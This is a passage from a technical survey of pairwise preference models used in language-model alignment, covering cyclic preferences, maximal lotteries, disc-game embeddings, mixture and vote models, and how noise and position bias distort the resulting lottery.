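| Any of these, on the fitted Bradley–Terry matrix | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.100 |

Log-odds give more weight to lopsided votes. The most lopsided vote here is between B and C, so using log-odds raises A's share, and C then wins 51.9% of comparisons against the lottery. The effect grows as votes approach unanimity. If 99% of annotators preferred B to C instead of 90%, A's share would be 0.710 with win probabilities and 0.850 with log-odds, and the exploitability of the log-odds lottery would rise to 0.048.

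Shi and colleagues determine which payoffs preserve the lottery's basic properties. One such property is that the equilibrium stays within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. If no responses tie and the payoff function is continuous at 50%, this holds exactly when two conditions are met. The payoffs for a win probability and its complement must average to the payoff for a tie, and any win probability below 50% must have a lower payoff than a tie. Win probabilities and log-odds both meet these conditions, so with either payoff the equilibrium selects a Condorcet winner with certainty if one exists and mixes responses otherwise. Switching between the two changes only the responses' shares in a three-way cycle, but it can also change which responses receive any weight when the Smith set has four or more.

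## Models that can represent cycles

A preference model can't represent the worked example's cycle if it compares responses by subtracting one score from another. It can instead take both responses as input together, describe each response with several numbers and combine them by a different rule, or pool the verdicts of several judges who each rank the responses consistently.

### Reading both responses together

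The most direct option is a classifier that takes the prompt and both responses as a single text. PairRM, a ranking model that Jiang, Ren and Lin published in 2023, joins the three with special separators and uses a small output layer trained to predict the preferred response. Munos and colleagues instead phrase the comparison as an instruction. They tell a language model that it is an expert rater of summaries, give it a text and two summaries, and ask for the number of the better one. They pass the model's raw output for one arbitrarily chosen token (a unit of text) through the logistic function to estimate the probability that people prefer the first summary. They train the model on 92,820 human comparisons.

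Both designs compute P(y preferred to y′) = σ(g(x, y, y′)), where x is the prompt and g is the whole network. The predictions for A and B and for B and C do not constrain the prediction for A and C, so a large enough network can represent any preference matrix. It can also make predictions for pairs that nobody has compared, because it uses the same weights for every pair.

A pairwise preference model needs more computation than a reward model. A full matrix for K responses has K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair needs its own run of the network. Hosseini and colleagues used 64 samples with Best-of-Nash. A full matrix for that many responses takes 2,016 runs, while a reward model needs 64. The difference matters less when developers train a policy, because the algorithm of Munos and colleagues draws only two responses at a time and compares them in one run.

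The model's output can also depend on which response comes first. Munos and colleagues assume in their theory that swapping the responses turns a probability p into 1 − p, but a network that reads text in order does not guarantee this. Zhang and colleagues report that the output remains highly asymmetric even when developers shuffle the order of the responses in the training data. Suppose a classifier gives A a 65% chance against B when A comes first, and gives B a 55% chance when B comes first. The two entries add up to 120% instead of 100%, so they do not form a valid preference matrix. Averaging the two estimates for A, 65% and 45%, gives 55% and restores the symmetry but doubles the number of runs to 4,032 for 64 responses.

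### Vectors in place of scores

Embedding models run the network once per response, as a reward model does, but each run produces a vector instead of a score. Using a vector is not enough to allow cycles. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) considers giving each player a vector of ratings and multiplying it by a shared vector of weights. The product is one number per player, so comparing players by the difference between their products is equivalent to using ordinary Elo ratings. Reward models that rate a response on several qualities and add up the ratings have the same limit. To allow cycles, the rule that compares two vectors must not reduce to a difference of scores. It must also change sign when the responses are swapped, so that the two probabilities add up to one.

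*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) reviews several such rules. In a 2005 model by Causeur and Husson, each item is a point in a plane, and the distance between two points is the size of the log-odds that one item beats the other. A distance has no sign, so the sign comes from the data and favors whichever item won most of the pair's comparisons. The model can therefore represent cycles, but it gives no favorite for two items that have never been compared.

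Chen and Joachims removed that limitation in 2016 with the blade-chest model, which they designed for games and sports. Each player has a blade vector for its strengths, a chest vector for its weaknesses and an ordinary score γ:

log-odds of a over b = a_blade · b_chest − b_blade · a_chest + γ(a) − γ(b)

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Player a gains when its strengths match b's weaknesses, and loses when b's strengths match a's weaknesses. If all blades and chests are zero, only the scores remain and the model is Bradley–Terry. A second version uses squared distances between blades and chests instead of products. Multiplying out the squares gives twice the product version plus a difference of scores, so the two versions can represent the same matrices when γ is free.

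*A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) stacks each player's blade and chest into one vector. It compares two stacked vectors v and w by computing v · Σw, where Σ is a square table of numbers in which entries mirrored across the diagonal have opposite signs. Duan and colleagues learn Σ from the data, whereas the blade-chest model fixes it in advance. They train an unrestricted table and subtract its mirror image, which guarantees the right signs.

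Balduzzi and his co-authors reached a similar formula through the split of the log-odds into a transitive and a cyclic part. Their multidimensional Elo keeps an ordinary rating r for the transitive part and gives each player an additional vector c to approximate the cyclic part. With two coordinates per vector, the log-odds of i over j are

r(i) − r(j) + c₁(i)c₂(j) − c₂(i)c₁(j).

They tested it on eight Go programs, seven versions of AlphaGo and a rival called Zen. Three of the programs formed a cycle:

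| Pair | Observed | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) over AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy network) over Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen over AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo reverses two of the three majorities, as the Bradley–Terry fit does in the worked example, while the extended model gets all three right. But the extended model has three numbers per program, 24 in all, to describe only 28 pairs, so a close fit is not surprising.

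The ratings in such a model do not always match the majority order. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) proves that, even when a game has a consistent order, multidimensional Elo ratings may not follow it.

### Cycles as turns around a circle

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, study the simplest rule of this kind on its own, under the name disc game. Each player is a point in a disc, and the score of v = (v₁, v₂) over w = (w₁, w₂) is

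s(v over w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

This is the blade-chest model with a single number for each blade and chest and no separate scores. If v and w are drawn as arrows from the center, the score is the product of their lengths and the sine of the counterclockwise angle from v to w. A player therefore beats every player less than half a turn counterclockwise from it.

Three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, form a cycle. Let A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866) and C = (−0.5, −0.866). The scores are:

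- A over B: 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- B over C: (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- C over A: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

If these scores are log-odds, each response beats the next with probability σ(0.866), or about 70%. Multiplying all three scores by 0.468 would lower each probability to 60%.

Arrows of different lengths can reproduce the worked example exactly. With A = (1, 0), B = (−2.71, 0.405) and C = (−2.71, −0.405), the scores are 0.405 for A over B, 2.197 for B over C and 0.405 for C over A. These are the log-odds of 60%, 90% and 60%.

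The picture also shows the equilibrium when the payoffs are log-odds. A lottery's average score against any response depends only on the weighted average of its arrows. If that average is at the center, the lottery's average score is zero against every response. In the worked example, this happens with weights of 0.730 on A and 0.135 on each of B and C, which match the log-odds equilibrium of the true matrix. A needs the most weight to balance the other two because its arrow is the shortest.

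Bradley–Terry is the special case in which one coordinate is the same for every response, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If each response has the vector (r, 1), where r is its score, then

s(y over y′) = r(y) × 1 − 1 × r(y′) = r(y) − r(y′).

All these arrows end on the horizontal line at height 1, so they lie in the upper half of the plane. They cannot form a cycle, because each step of a cycle turns counterclockwise by less than half a turn, and the steps must add up to at least one full turn to return to the starting point. The response with the highest score has the arrow furthest clockwise and beats all the others. No weighted average of the arrows can be at the center either, because every arrow points upward.

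The second coordinate can vary without creating a cycle, provided that it stays positive. Write the vector as (u, h), with height h. The score of y over y′ is then

h(y) × h(y′) × (u(y)/h(y) − u(y′)/h(y′)).

The ratio u/h sets the order of the responses, and the two heights scale the gap between them. Xing's account of annotators who pay more attention to some comparisons than to others has a similar form. Because of this scaling, a plane can represent preferences that have a consistent order but whose probabilities no score differences can reproduce. For instance, the vectors A = (0.405, 0.092), B = (0, 1) and C = (−2.197, 0.5) give A a 60% chance of being preferred to either B or C, and B a 90% chance of being preferred to C. Bertrand and colleagues use this flexibility when they split the whole table of log-odds into disc games, with no separate Elo rating.

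### The General Preference Model

The General Preference Model applies the disc game to language-model responses. Zhang and colleagues start from a pretrained language model and add two small output components. The first reads the network's final internal state after the prompt and one response, and produces a vector with 2k coordinates, the preference embedding. These coordinates form k pairs, and each pair is a point in its own plane. The second component reads only the prompt and produces a weight λ for each plane, which is never negative. The score of one response over another is the weighted sum of k disc games:

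s(y over y′) = λ₁ × (v₁v′₂ − v₂v′₁) + λ₂ × (v₃v′₄ − v₄v′₃) + … + λₖ × (v₂ₖ₋₁v′₂ₖ − v₂ₖv′₂ₖ₋₁)

Here v is the embedding of y and v′ is the embedding of y′. Zhang and colleagues write the same rule with an operator that rotates v by 90 degrees in every plane before taking its dot product with v′. They prove that any operator that preserves vector length and makes the score change sign when the responses are swapped is this one, up to a rotation of the coordinates. Fixing the operator in advance therefore loses no generality.

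Swapping the responses reverses the sign of every term, so the two probabilities add up to one. A response compared with itself scores zero, which gives a probability of exactly 50%. The General Preference Model has both properties for any embeddings, whereas a classifier has to learn them.

The weights let the prompt determine how much each plane counts. With a single plane, a weight can make a majority larger or smaller but cannot reverse it. With several planes, two responses may each win in a different plane, and the weights can determine which one wins overall. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the planes may come to represent qualities such as helpfulness, correctness or style. The training data do not label these qualities, so a plane need not match any of them.

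The network runs once per response to compute its embedding, so filling a matrix for K responses takes K runs. The number of pairs still grows with the square of K, but comparing two embeddings with eight coordinates each takes only a few multiplications. For 64 responses, the language model runs 64 times, while the classifier needs 2,016 runs, one for each pair.

The model divides the score by a constant β and applies the logistic function. Training minimizes the average logistic loss over the annotators' choices, the same kind of loss used for Bradley–Terry. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.1, which multiplies the log-odds by ten. The model would then predict majorities of more than 99.9% for the three arrows at 120 degrees if their plane had a weight of 1.

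They also scale every embedding to length 1 to keep training stable, which restricts a model with only one plane. Around a three-way cycle of unit arrows, no score can exceed the sum of the other two, for the same reason that no side of a triangle can. In the worked example, 2.197 is larger than 0.405 + 0.405, so a single plane of unit arrows cannot represent it. With a second plane, A can have a short arrow in the first and the rest of its length in the second, where B and C have none. Bradley–Terry also needs a spare plane under this scaling, because its vectors (r, 1) have different lengths.

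The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, a later design, adds an ordinary score back to these embeddings, much as multidimensional Elo does.

### How many dimensions are enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that preference embeddings with enough coordinates can reproduce any table of log-odds. Their construction gives each of the n responses its own plane, for a total of 2n coordinates. In the plane of response i, the first coordinate is 1 for i and 0 for every other response, and the second coordinate of any response j is half the log-odds of i over j. When the model compares i with j, the planes of i and j each contribute half of the log-odds. The other planes contribute nothing, because both responses have a first coordinate of 0 there.

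This construction uses more coordinates than necessary. A second theorem shows that n coordinates suffice when n is even. The exact minimum is the rank of the log-odds table, which is the largest number of its rows such that none is a combination of the others. The rank is always even for tables whose entries change sign when the responses are swapped, as Balduzzi and colleagues note, so an odd n never requires more than n − 1 coordinates. Three responses need at most two, nine need at most eight, and 64 may need 64. A Bradley–Terry table has rank two for any number of responses, unless all the scores are equal.

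Two coordinates can represent a cycle of any length, as arrows spaced evenly around a circle, each beating the next. But those coordinates also fix the results between responses that are not neighbors in the cycle. If each of n responses beats the next by the same margin and ties with every response that isn't its neighbor, the table's rank is n − 2 when n is even and n − 1 when n is odd.

The theorems guarantee that suitable vectors exist, but training may not find them. The theorems also require finite log-odds, so the model can only approach a unanimous preference. Zhang and colleagues tested embeddings with two to eight coordinates. Eight coordinates are enough to represent every possible table for up to nine responses, before the vectors are scaled to length 1. For longer lists, the model relies on preferences having a simpler structure than an arbitrary matrix. A model with n coordinates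 for each of n responses would store n² numbers to describe n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

### Mixtures and votes of consistent judges

A mixture model produces cycles from annotators who are each consistent. It divides annotators into types, gives every type its own Bradley–Terry scores, and averages the types' predicted probabilities:

P(y preferred to y′) = Σ w(t) × σ(r_t(y) − r_t(y′)),

where w(t) is the share of annotators of type t and r_t holds that type's scores. The model has to average the probabilities, not the scores, because average scores would give each response a single number again. It is as cheap to run as an embedding model, since one run of a network can produce a response's scores for all types.

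Mixtures of Bradley–Terry annotators cannot represent every cycle. In any such mixture, the probabilities around a three-way loop add up to less than 200%, so at least one majority in the cycle must be below two thirds. No mixture can reproduce the worked example, where the sum is 210%.

Cycles can also arise without types if annotators perceive some responses less consistently than others. The derivation of Bradley–Terry from annotators' errors assumes that the errors have the same distribution for every response. Makhijani and Ugander recall a set of four dice by the statistician Bradley Efron that shows what can happen without this assumption:

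| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

Each die beats the next two thirds of the time, and D beats A equally often. A response like C would impress a third of annotators greatly and disappoint the rest. Different amounts of symmetric noise would not produce a cycle, because the response with the higher average would still win each comparison more than half the time. Trybula showed in 1965 that the strength of such cycles is limited. The weakest majority in a cycle of three independent quantities cannot exceed about 61.8%. For four the limit is two thirds, and it approaches three quarters as the cycle gets longer.

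Makhijani and Ugander's own design, the majority-vote model, avoids these limits. Each item has three scores, which might stand for accuracy, clarity and tone. In every comparison, the model adds fresh noise to the difference on each score, and the item that comes out ahead on at least two of the three wins. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of coming out ahead on each score, then

P(y preferred to y′) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

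With one score instead of three, the model becomes Bradley–Terry or Thurstone, depending on the noise. Every comparison in this model involves a vote, whereas each annotator in a mixture judges by one set of scores. This model can therefore describe individual annotators whose preferences are circular because they pick whichever response is better on most qualities.

The scores A = (1, 3, −1), B = (−1, 1, 3) and C = (3, −1, 1) show the difference. Each response leads the next by 2 on two of the scores and trails it by 4 on the third. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the size of these gaps. With logistic noise, each response beats the next with these probabilities:

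| Lead on two of the scores | Add the three scores | Judge by one score at random (mixture) | Majority of the three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52.7% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 59.3% | 78.0% |
| 4 | 50% | 65.5% | 96.4% |

The cycle disappears when the model adds the scores, because the two leads and the deficit cancel. The mixture approaches its limit of two thirds, while the vote approaches 100%.

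Makhijani and Ugander prove that three scores per item can represent a cycle of any length, with every majority as close to unanimous as desired. They start with three items like those above and place each further item halfway between the previous one and the first. The gaps halve with every item added, so a longer cycle of the same strength needs much larger scores.

They also prove that the model can match any probabilities among three items as closely as desired. For each pair, one score strongly favors the first item and another strongly favors the second, so the remaining score decides the vote. With the scores A = (0.405, 0, 0), B = (0, −7.803, 10) and C = (10, −10, 0.405), the model reproduces the worked example to within a tenth of a percentage point. The model can't match every possible matrix of probabilities for five or more items.

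Makhijani and Ugander compared their vote model with blade-chest and a three-dimensional version of Causeur and Husson's model on nine datasets of elections, joke ratings and a fighting game. All three models had the same number of parameters. The differences were small except on the joke ratings, where the vote model's error in predicted probabilities was 0.021 and both rivals' was 0.031. In the strongest cycle that the vote model learned from the fighting game, the weakest majority was 59%. Dice could also produce a cycle of that strength, so fitting these data did not require the model's ability to represent stronger cycles.

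### What fitting loses

When developers fit Bradley–Terry scores, the logarithm of the likelihood is concave. It has the shape of a single hill, so a procedure that keeps moving uphill cannot get stuck on a lower peak. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no model that allows cycles has this property if it computes each preference from parameters belonging to the two items. A shortened version of their proof runs as follows:

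1. Let f(a, b) be the probability that an item with parameters a beats an item with parameters b. Suppose that the logarithm of f is concave and that f(a, b), f(b, c) and f(c, a) are all above one half.
2. Average the three pairs (a, b), (b, c) and (c, a). Both positions now contain the same average, m = (a + b + c)/3. By concavity, log f(m, m) is at least the average of the three logarithms, so f(m, m) is above one half.
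3. An item with parameters m must beat an identical item exactly half the time, which contradicts step 2.

The same argument works for cycles of any length and parameters with any number of dimensions. It applies to blade-chest, multidimensional Elo, mixtures, votes and dice, so a more sophisticated comparison rule cannot restore the guarantee. Developers who fit such a model may reach different solutions from different starting points and cannot be sure that any of them is the best.

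Losing the guarantee of a global optimum may matter little in practice. Makhijani and Ugander repeated each fit five times, and the solutions for a given model had nearly the same likelihood. Different solutions can also make identical predictions. In a disc game, for example, rotating all the arrows by the same angle leaves every score unchanged. Training a language model's reward network with Bradley–Terry isn't guaranteed to find a global optimum either, because the likelihood is concave in the scores but not in the weights of the network that produces them.

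The theorem also allows models whose learned parameters do not belong to individual items. If developers fix the response vectors in advance and learn only Duan and colleagues' table Σ, the log-odds are a linear function of the entries of Σ, so the log-likelihood is concave. The model can still represent cycles. How well it fits depends on whether the fixed vectors contain the features that matter to annotators.

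Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, argue that many real comparisons do not follow a single global ranking. They therefore estimate the whole table of preferences, assuming that it has approximately low rank. This turns the fit into a convex optimization problem, which has no local solutions worse than the best one. Their method suits a fixed list of players who meet repeatedly. It does not by itself provide preferences for responses outside the table, such as each new response a language model writes.

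## How models that allow cycles can get the lottery wrong

A preference model that allows cycles can still be misspecified, and the second stage then computes the maximal lottery from an incorrect preference matrix. Even a correctly specified model has more parameters than Bradley–Terry to estimate from the same comparisons, so sampling noise can distort the lottery.

### A dominant response that two dimensions cannot hold

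If the worked example had a fourth response, D, that 60% of annotators preferred to each of A, B and C, then D would be the Condorcet winner. The true maximal lottery would always return D, even though A, B and C would still form a cycle.

In a two-coordinate embedding, a response beats only those whose arrows lie less than half a turn counterclockwise from its own. If D beats A, B and C, their three arrows must therefore lie in the same half of the plane, so A, B and C cannot form a cycle.

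The same conclusion follows from an identity that holds for any four arrows in a plane, where s is the score of one response over another:

s(B over C) × s(D over A) + s(C over A) × s(D over B) + s(A over B) × s(D over C) = 0.

In a cycle, the first factor in each term is positive. If D also beat all three responses, every term would be positive and the sum could not be zero.

The fit therefore has to give something up. If annotators compare all six pairs equally often, the best fits are:

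| Pair | True probability | Two-coordinate embedding | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 58.2% | 42.4% |
| B over C | 90% | 90.5% | 65.0% |
| C over A | 60% | 58.2% | 42.3% |
| D over A | 60% | 47.6% | 60.1% |
| D over B | 60% | 58.2% | 52.6% |
| D over C | 60% | 58.2% | 67.3% |

A model that fits the true preferences more closely can still give a worse lottery. The embedding keeps the cycle and reverses only one majority, D over A. Its maximal lottery puts just under 44% on each of A and D and about 13% on C, but D truly wins 55.6% of comparisons against that mixture. Bradley–Terry reverses two majorities, and its average divergence from the truth is about nine times as large. But it ranks D first because D has the highest win count, so its lottery correctly puts all the probability on D.

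A two-dimensional model can't represent a response that loses to all three members of the cycle either, since reversing its arrow would make it beat them all. If each of A, B and C beats it 60% of the time, the best fit gives it a 52.4% chance of beating A. This error does little harm. The bad response gets no weight, the shares of A, B and C become 71%, 14% and 14%, and the exploitability is only 0.014.

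Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) prove in *A Theory of Tournament Representations* that these two patterns are the only obstacles in two dimensions. If there are no ties and no three-way cycle has a fourth response that beats all its members or loses to all of them, two coordinates can reproduce the direction of every majority, though not necessarily its size. They checked 114 real tables of majorities, each with 5 to 23 items, from sources such as elections and surveys about sushi and cars, and two coordinates were enough for 76. For the remaining tables with at most nine items, they calculated an upper limit on the number of coordinates needed, which was always four or six.

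### Fixed dimensions and an unlimited list of responses

A second plane solves the problem with D. A, B and C keep their arrows in the first plane, and D goes at its center. In the second plane, A, B and C each get the vector (0, 1) and D gets (0.405, 0). D then has log-odds of 0.405 against each of the others, which is a 60% majority, and the scores among A, B and C do not change. The same method works for any embedding, so representing a response that beats all the others by an equal margin never requires more than one extra plane.

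*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* states in Theorem 4.7 that the General Preference Model can represent a cycle together with a response that beats all its members if and only if the model has more than one plane. It also states that, for any fixed number of planes, there is a cycle that no embedding can preserve while leaving room for such a response.

The proof of the second claim establishes less than the theorem states, because it rules out only one arrangement of the vectors. It spaces the members of a long cycle evenly around a circle and gives each member the same arrow in every plane. A new response's total score against them then follows a sine wave around the circle, so it must be negative somewhere. But the same preferences can also be embedded with the whole cycle in the first plane, using longer arrows, which leaves the second plane free for the dominant response. The result could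 still matter in practice if training happens to spread a cycle over all the planes.

A sound version follows from the results of Rajkumar and colleagues. They prove that the number of coordinates needed to represent every pattern of majorities among n responses grows at least in proportion to √n. For any fixed number of coordinates, some pattern therefore doesn't fit, and it can be turned into one with a Condorcet winner:

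1. Take a pattern that doesn't fit and pick any response in it, D.
2. For each response that beats D, reverse its result against D and against every response that D beats. D now beats all the others.
3. Suppose an embedding fitted this new pattern. Reversing the arrows of the responses that originally beat D would undo the changes and give an embedding of the original pattern, which is impossible. So the new pattern doesn't fit either.

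Two coordinates can represent any consistent order, so the other responses in the new pattern must contain a cycle. A fitted model has to get at least one majority wrong. If it only makes errors in majorities between the other responses, the lottery still returns D. If it reverses one of D's majorities, D is no longer the Condorcet winner of the fitted matrix and the lottery changes.

None of this contradicts Zhang and colleagues' theorem that preference embeddings can express any table of log-odds. The theorem allows as many coordinates as a given list of responses requires, but developers fix the number before training, and the language model then keeps producing new responses.

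### Adding a score back

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes as a repair, gives each response a score r as well as an embedding. The log-odds of y over y′ are

(r(y) − r(y′)) + g(y, y′),

where g is the weighted sum of disc games from the General Preference Model. Since Bradley–Terry is a special case of the disc game, the hybrid is a General Preference Model with one plane reserved for ranking.

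The hybrid reproduces the original cycle exactly with scores of 0.597 for B, 0 for A and −0.597 for C, and three evenly spaced arrows. It can then put D on top by giving it a score above 1.76. Every arrow has length 1, so g never exceeds 1.16 in this case, and a score that high makes D beat the other three whichever way its arrow points.

The general argument for the hybrid is again that the cyclic term is bounded, so a large enough score overrides it. But the implementation also clips r to between −δ and δ, which limits how far any response can lead. The weights on the disc games depend on the prompt and have no stated upper limit. The guarantee therefore holds only if the largest possible lead in score exceeds the largest cyclic term.

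The model is also meant to separate the transitive part of preferences from the cyclic part, and this depends on an assumption about the average embedding. Let m be the average over all responses, and write each embedding as m + u. Multiplying out a disc game gives

s(m + u over m + u′) = s(u over m) − s(u′ over m) + s(u over u′).

The first two terms are a score difference. They vanish for every pair of responses only if m is zero. Otherwise, the term that should be purely cyclic contains part of the ranking. The paper argues that the average embedding is zero because the embeddings have length 1 and point evenly in all directions, but nothing in training enforces the even spread. In one trained model with two coordinates, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), which has length 0.53. The length would be 1 if all the embeddings were identical. The paper acknowledges that the cyclic term may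 carry some of the transitive signal.

This mixing does not affect the lottery as long as the second stage uses the full log-odds, because the two terms have the same sum however the model divides it. It matters for procedures that treat the terms differently, such as Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization, the training method proposed with the model. This method begins with the ranking and phases in the cycles. In the main experiments, training lasts three rounds, and round t multiplies the score difference by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t. The weight of the cyclic term is 0 in the first round and 0.42 in the third, when the score difference has a weight of 1.58.

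These weights, applied to the original three responses with a perfect split, make B the Condorcet winner in all three rounds, and B is also the Bradley–Terry answer. The cycle would reappear only in round 16. The method's convergence theorem is about many rounds, so it gives little assurance after three.

### Estimating both parts with their uncertainty

For a fixed list of items, Okahara and colleagues separate the two parts without an assumption about averages. In their Bayesian intransitive Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of i over j are

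s(i) − s(j) + Σ Φ(i, j, k),

where the sum runs over every third item k, and Φ(i, j, k) is a flow round the triangle of i, j and k that changes sign with the direction of travel. The flows make up the cyclic part of the log-odds, so they cannot carry any of the ranking.

The model is Bayesian, so it uses the data to update a prior distribution over its parameters. The cyclic part has a horseshoe prior, which pulls most flows close to zero but lets a flow stay large if the comparisons strongly support it. The result is a distribution over whole preference matrices, which shows how uncertain the presence of a cycle is. A single fitted matrix would show only whether it contains a cycle. For example, Okahara and colleagues used records of 503 aggressive encounters among nine guanacos to estimate a 63% probability that the animals' dominance relations follow a consistent order.

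They also simulated ten items with strong cyclic structure and 20 comparisons per pair. The 95% intervals from a Bayesian version of Bradley–Terry contained the true log-odds only 36% of the time. Intervals from the new model did so 93% of the time, but they were more than twice as wide, averaging 1.74 compared with 0.78. Around an estimate of 50%, an interval of that width runs from about 30% to 70%, so the model often can't identify which item a 60% majority prefers, and this leaves the lottery undetermined.

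The prior can also remove a real cycle. In the worked example, shrinking the cyclic part by more than about 40% makes B the Condorcet winner, so with few comparisons the model may return the same lottery as Bradley–Terry. Its estimates for pairs that nobody compared are extrapolations. The computation it needs grows quickly with the number of items, though Okahara and colleagues suggest faster approximations. The model also cannot score a response outside the list.

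### Cycles that come from noise

Suppose three responses are equally good, and annotators compare each pair an odd number of times, so no pair can tie. Each majority is then a fair coin flip. Two of the eight possible results are cycles, one in each direction, so the data show a false cycle one time in four. When that happens, a model flexible enough to reproduce the observed frequencies will return a mixture of the three responses, even though the population's preferences don't require one.

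With more responses, false cycles usually appear. The chance that one of K equally good responses beats all the others by majority is K/2^(K − 1), which is 31% for five responses and 2% for ten. Mixing among equally good responses does no harm, though, because, as Halpern and colleagues note, ties can leave many maximal lotteries.

The mixture is a mistake when one response really is better. In the matrix where 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C, A is the Condorcet winner. The observed majorities still form a cycle 19% of the time with 11 comparisons per pair, and about 2% of the time with 101.

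An example from Khalaf and colleagues shows how much a small error can change the lottery. One group of users prefers model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each time by 80% to 20%. A second group agrees on two of these pairs but prefers model 3 to model 1 by the same margin, which makes a cycle. If the first group supplies 55% of the votes, model 1 beats model 3 with 53% and the lottery always picks model 1. If it supplies 45%, model 1 gets only 47% against model 3, and the lottery becomes 48% model 1, 5% model 2 and 48% model 3, after rounding. A change of six percentage points in one matrix entry therefore moves more than half the weight. Yet if the 55% mix is the true one, model 1 wins only 52.9% of comparisons against the mistaken lottery, because a lottery's exploitability cannot exceed the largest error in the matrix.

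Khalaf and colleagues propose a more robust lottery that maximizes the worst margin over a set of plausible matrices. Their guarantee for limited data covers uncertainty about the mix of user groups but assumes each group's matrix is known, so it does not cover false cycles caused by too few comparisons within a group.

### Too rigid or too noisy

Noise affects Bradley–Terry less because the model pools comparisons. If 450 comparisons among ten responses are spread evenly over the 45 pairs, each pair has ten comparisons, so its observed frequency has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Each response appears in 90 comparisons, so its average win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, and the Bradley–Terry ranking depends only on those averages.

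Pooling is more likely to help when the cycle is weak. In the original worked example, the closest Bradley–Terry matrix is wrong by 20 points on every pair, and the raw frequencies are typically more accurate than that after about six comparisons per pair. In a cycle of three 52% majorities, Bradley–Terry predicts 50% for every pair and is wrong by only 2 points. The raw frequencies need more than 600 comparisons per pair to be as accurate.

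Models between these extremes limit how complicated the cyclic structure can be. For the low-rank method of Lee and Chen, the average squared error in the probabilities is at most a constant times

C / √(pn),

where n is the number of items, p is roughly the share of pairs that have been compared, and C limits the complexity of the table. A higher C lets the model represent more cycles but raises the bound on its error. Lee and Chen also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. On professional matches of the video game *StarCraft II*, their model predicted 76.6% of results correctly and Bradley–Terry 71.3%. On men's tennis, where they found little sign of cycles, Bradley–Terry was slightly ahead, at 65.8% to 65.2%.

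In earlier work, Shah and colleagues proved that the best possible method can estimate any strongly transitive matrix almost as accurately as one from the much smaller Bradley–Terry class, although none of the fast methods they studied achieved this in every case. This suggests that assuming a consistent order reduces noise more than assuming the logistic formula does. Developers who trust that responses have a consistent order but doubt the formula might therefore drop the formula without needing much more data, but a model that allows cycles drops the assumption of order as well.

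Flexible models also constrain predictions less for pairs that nobody compared. If annotators in the worked example never see A and C together, Bradley–Terry still makes a definite prediction for that pair, though a badly wrong one. A two-coordinate embedding can match the two observed pairs perfectly and give A and C any probability, so its prediction depends on the starting point and details of training. Khalaf and colleagues record such pairs as ties. With a tie between A and C, the maximal lottery can be any mix of the two that gives A at least 80%, including A alone, and it never includes B.

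### When the first position has an advantage

If a classifier favors the first position, the order in which it reads the responses can change the lottery. Suppose it gives the first of two identical responses a 65% chance, and adds the same bonus, 0.619, to the first response's log-odds in every comparison. If it is otherwise perfect, its output for the original three responses is:

| Pair | First-named response read first | First-named response read second | Average |
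|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73.6% | 44.7% | 59.1% |
| B over C | 94.4% | 82.9% | 88.6% |
| C over A | 73.6% | 44.7% | 59.1% |

When this classifier compares A with B or A with C, whichever response comes first gets the majority. To save computation, developers might run each pair once, putting the response that is higher on their list first. If the list is A, B, C, then A beats both of the others and the lottery returns A alone. If it is B, A, C, the lottery returns B alone. The cycle remains only if the list is C, A, B. Collecting more comparisons from this classifier does not help, because the error isn't random.

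The bias can also create a cycle. For example, in the matrix where A is the Condorcet winner and the majorities are 60%, 60% and 90%, suppose the classifier reads A before B, B before C, and C before A. It then predicts that C beats A 55.3% of the time, which completes a cycle. The lottery becomes about 61% A, 7% B and 32% C, and A actually wins 54% of comparisons against this lottery.

Averaging the probabilities over both orders brings the worked example's lottery to 68% A, 16% B and 16% C, close to the correct 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Averaging the log-odds instead removes a constant position bonus completely. If the true log-odds of y over y′ are s and the bonus is b, the classifier's log-odds for y are s + b when y comes first and s − b when it comes second, which average to s. Neither kind of averaging removes a bias that depends on the response rather than its position, such as a tendency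 to overrate long answers.

Embedding models avoid position bias at prediction time because they read each response separately, but the human labels they learn from may still contain it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues, whose result assumes that indifferent annotators pick at random, warn that position bias needs separate treatment. The effect is extreme in the population with three types of annotators that Munos and colleagues describe, where two thirds are indifferent on each pair. If the indifferent annotators always pick the response they see first, that response gets either 67% or 100% of the votes, so the order of presentation decides every majority. Showing each pair in both orders equally often restores the correct figure. The response that the other third prefers gets 100% when shown first and 33% when shown second, which averages to 67%.

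## Experiments that compare the two kinds of model

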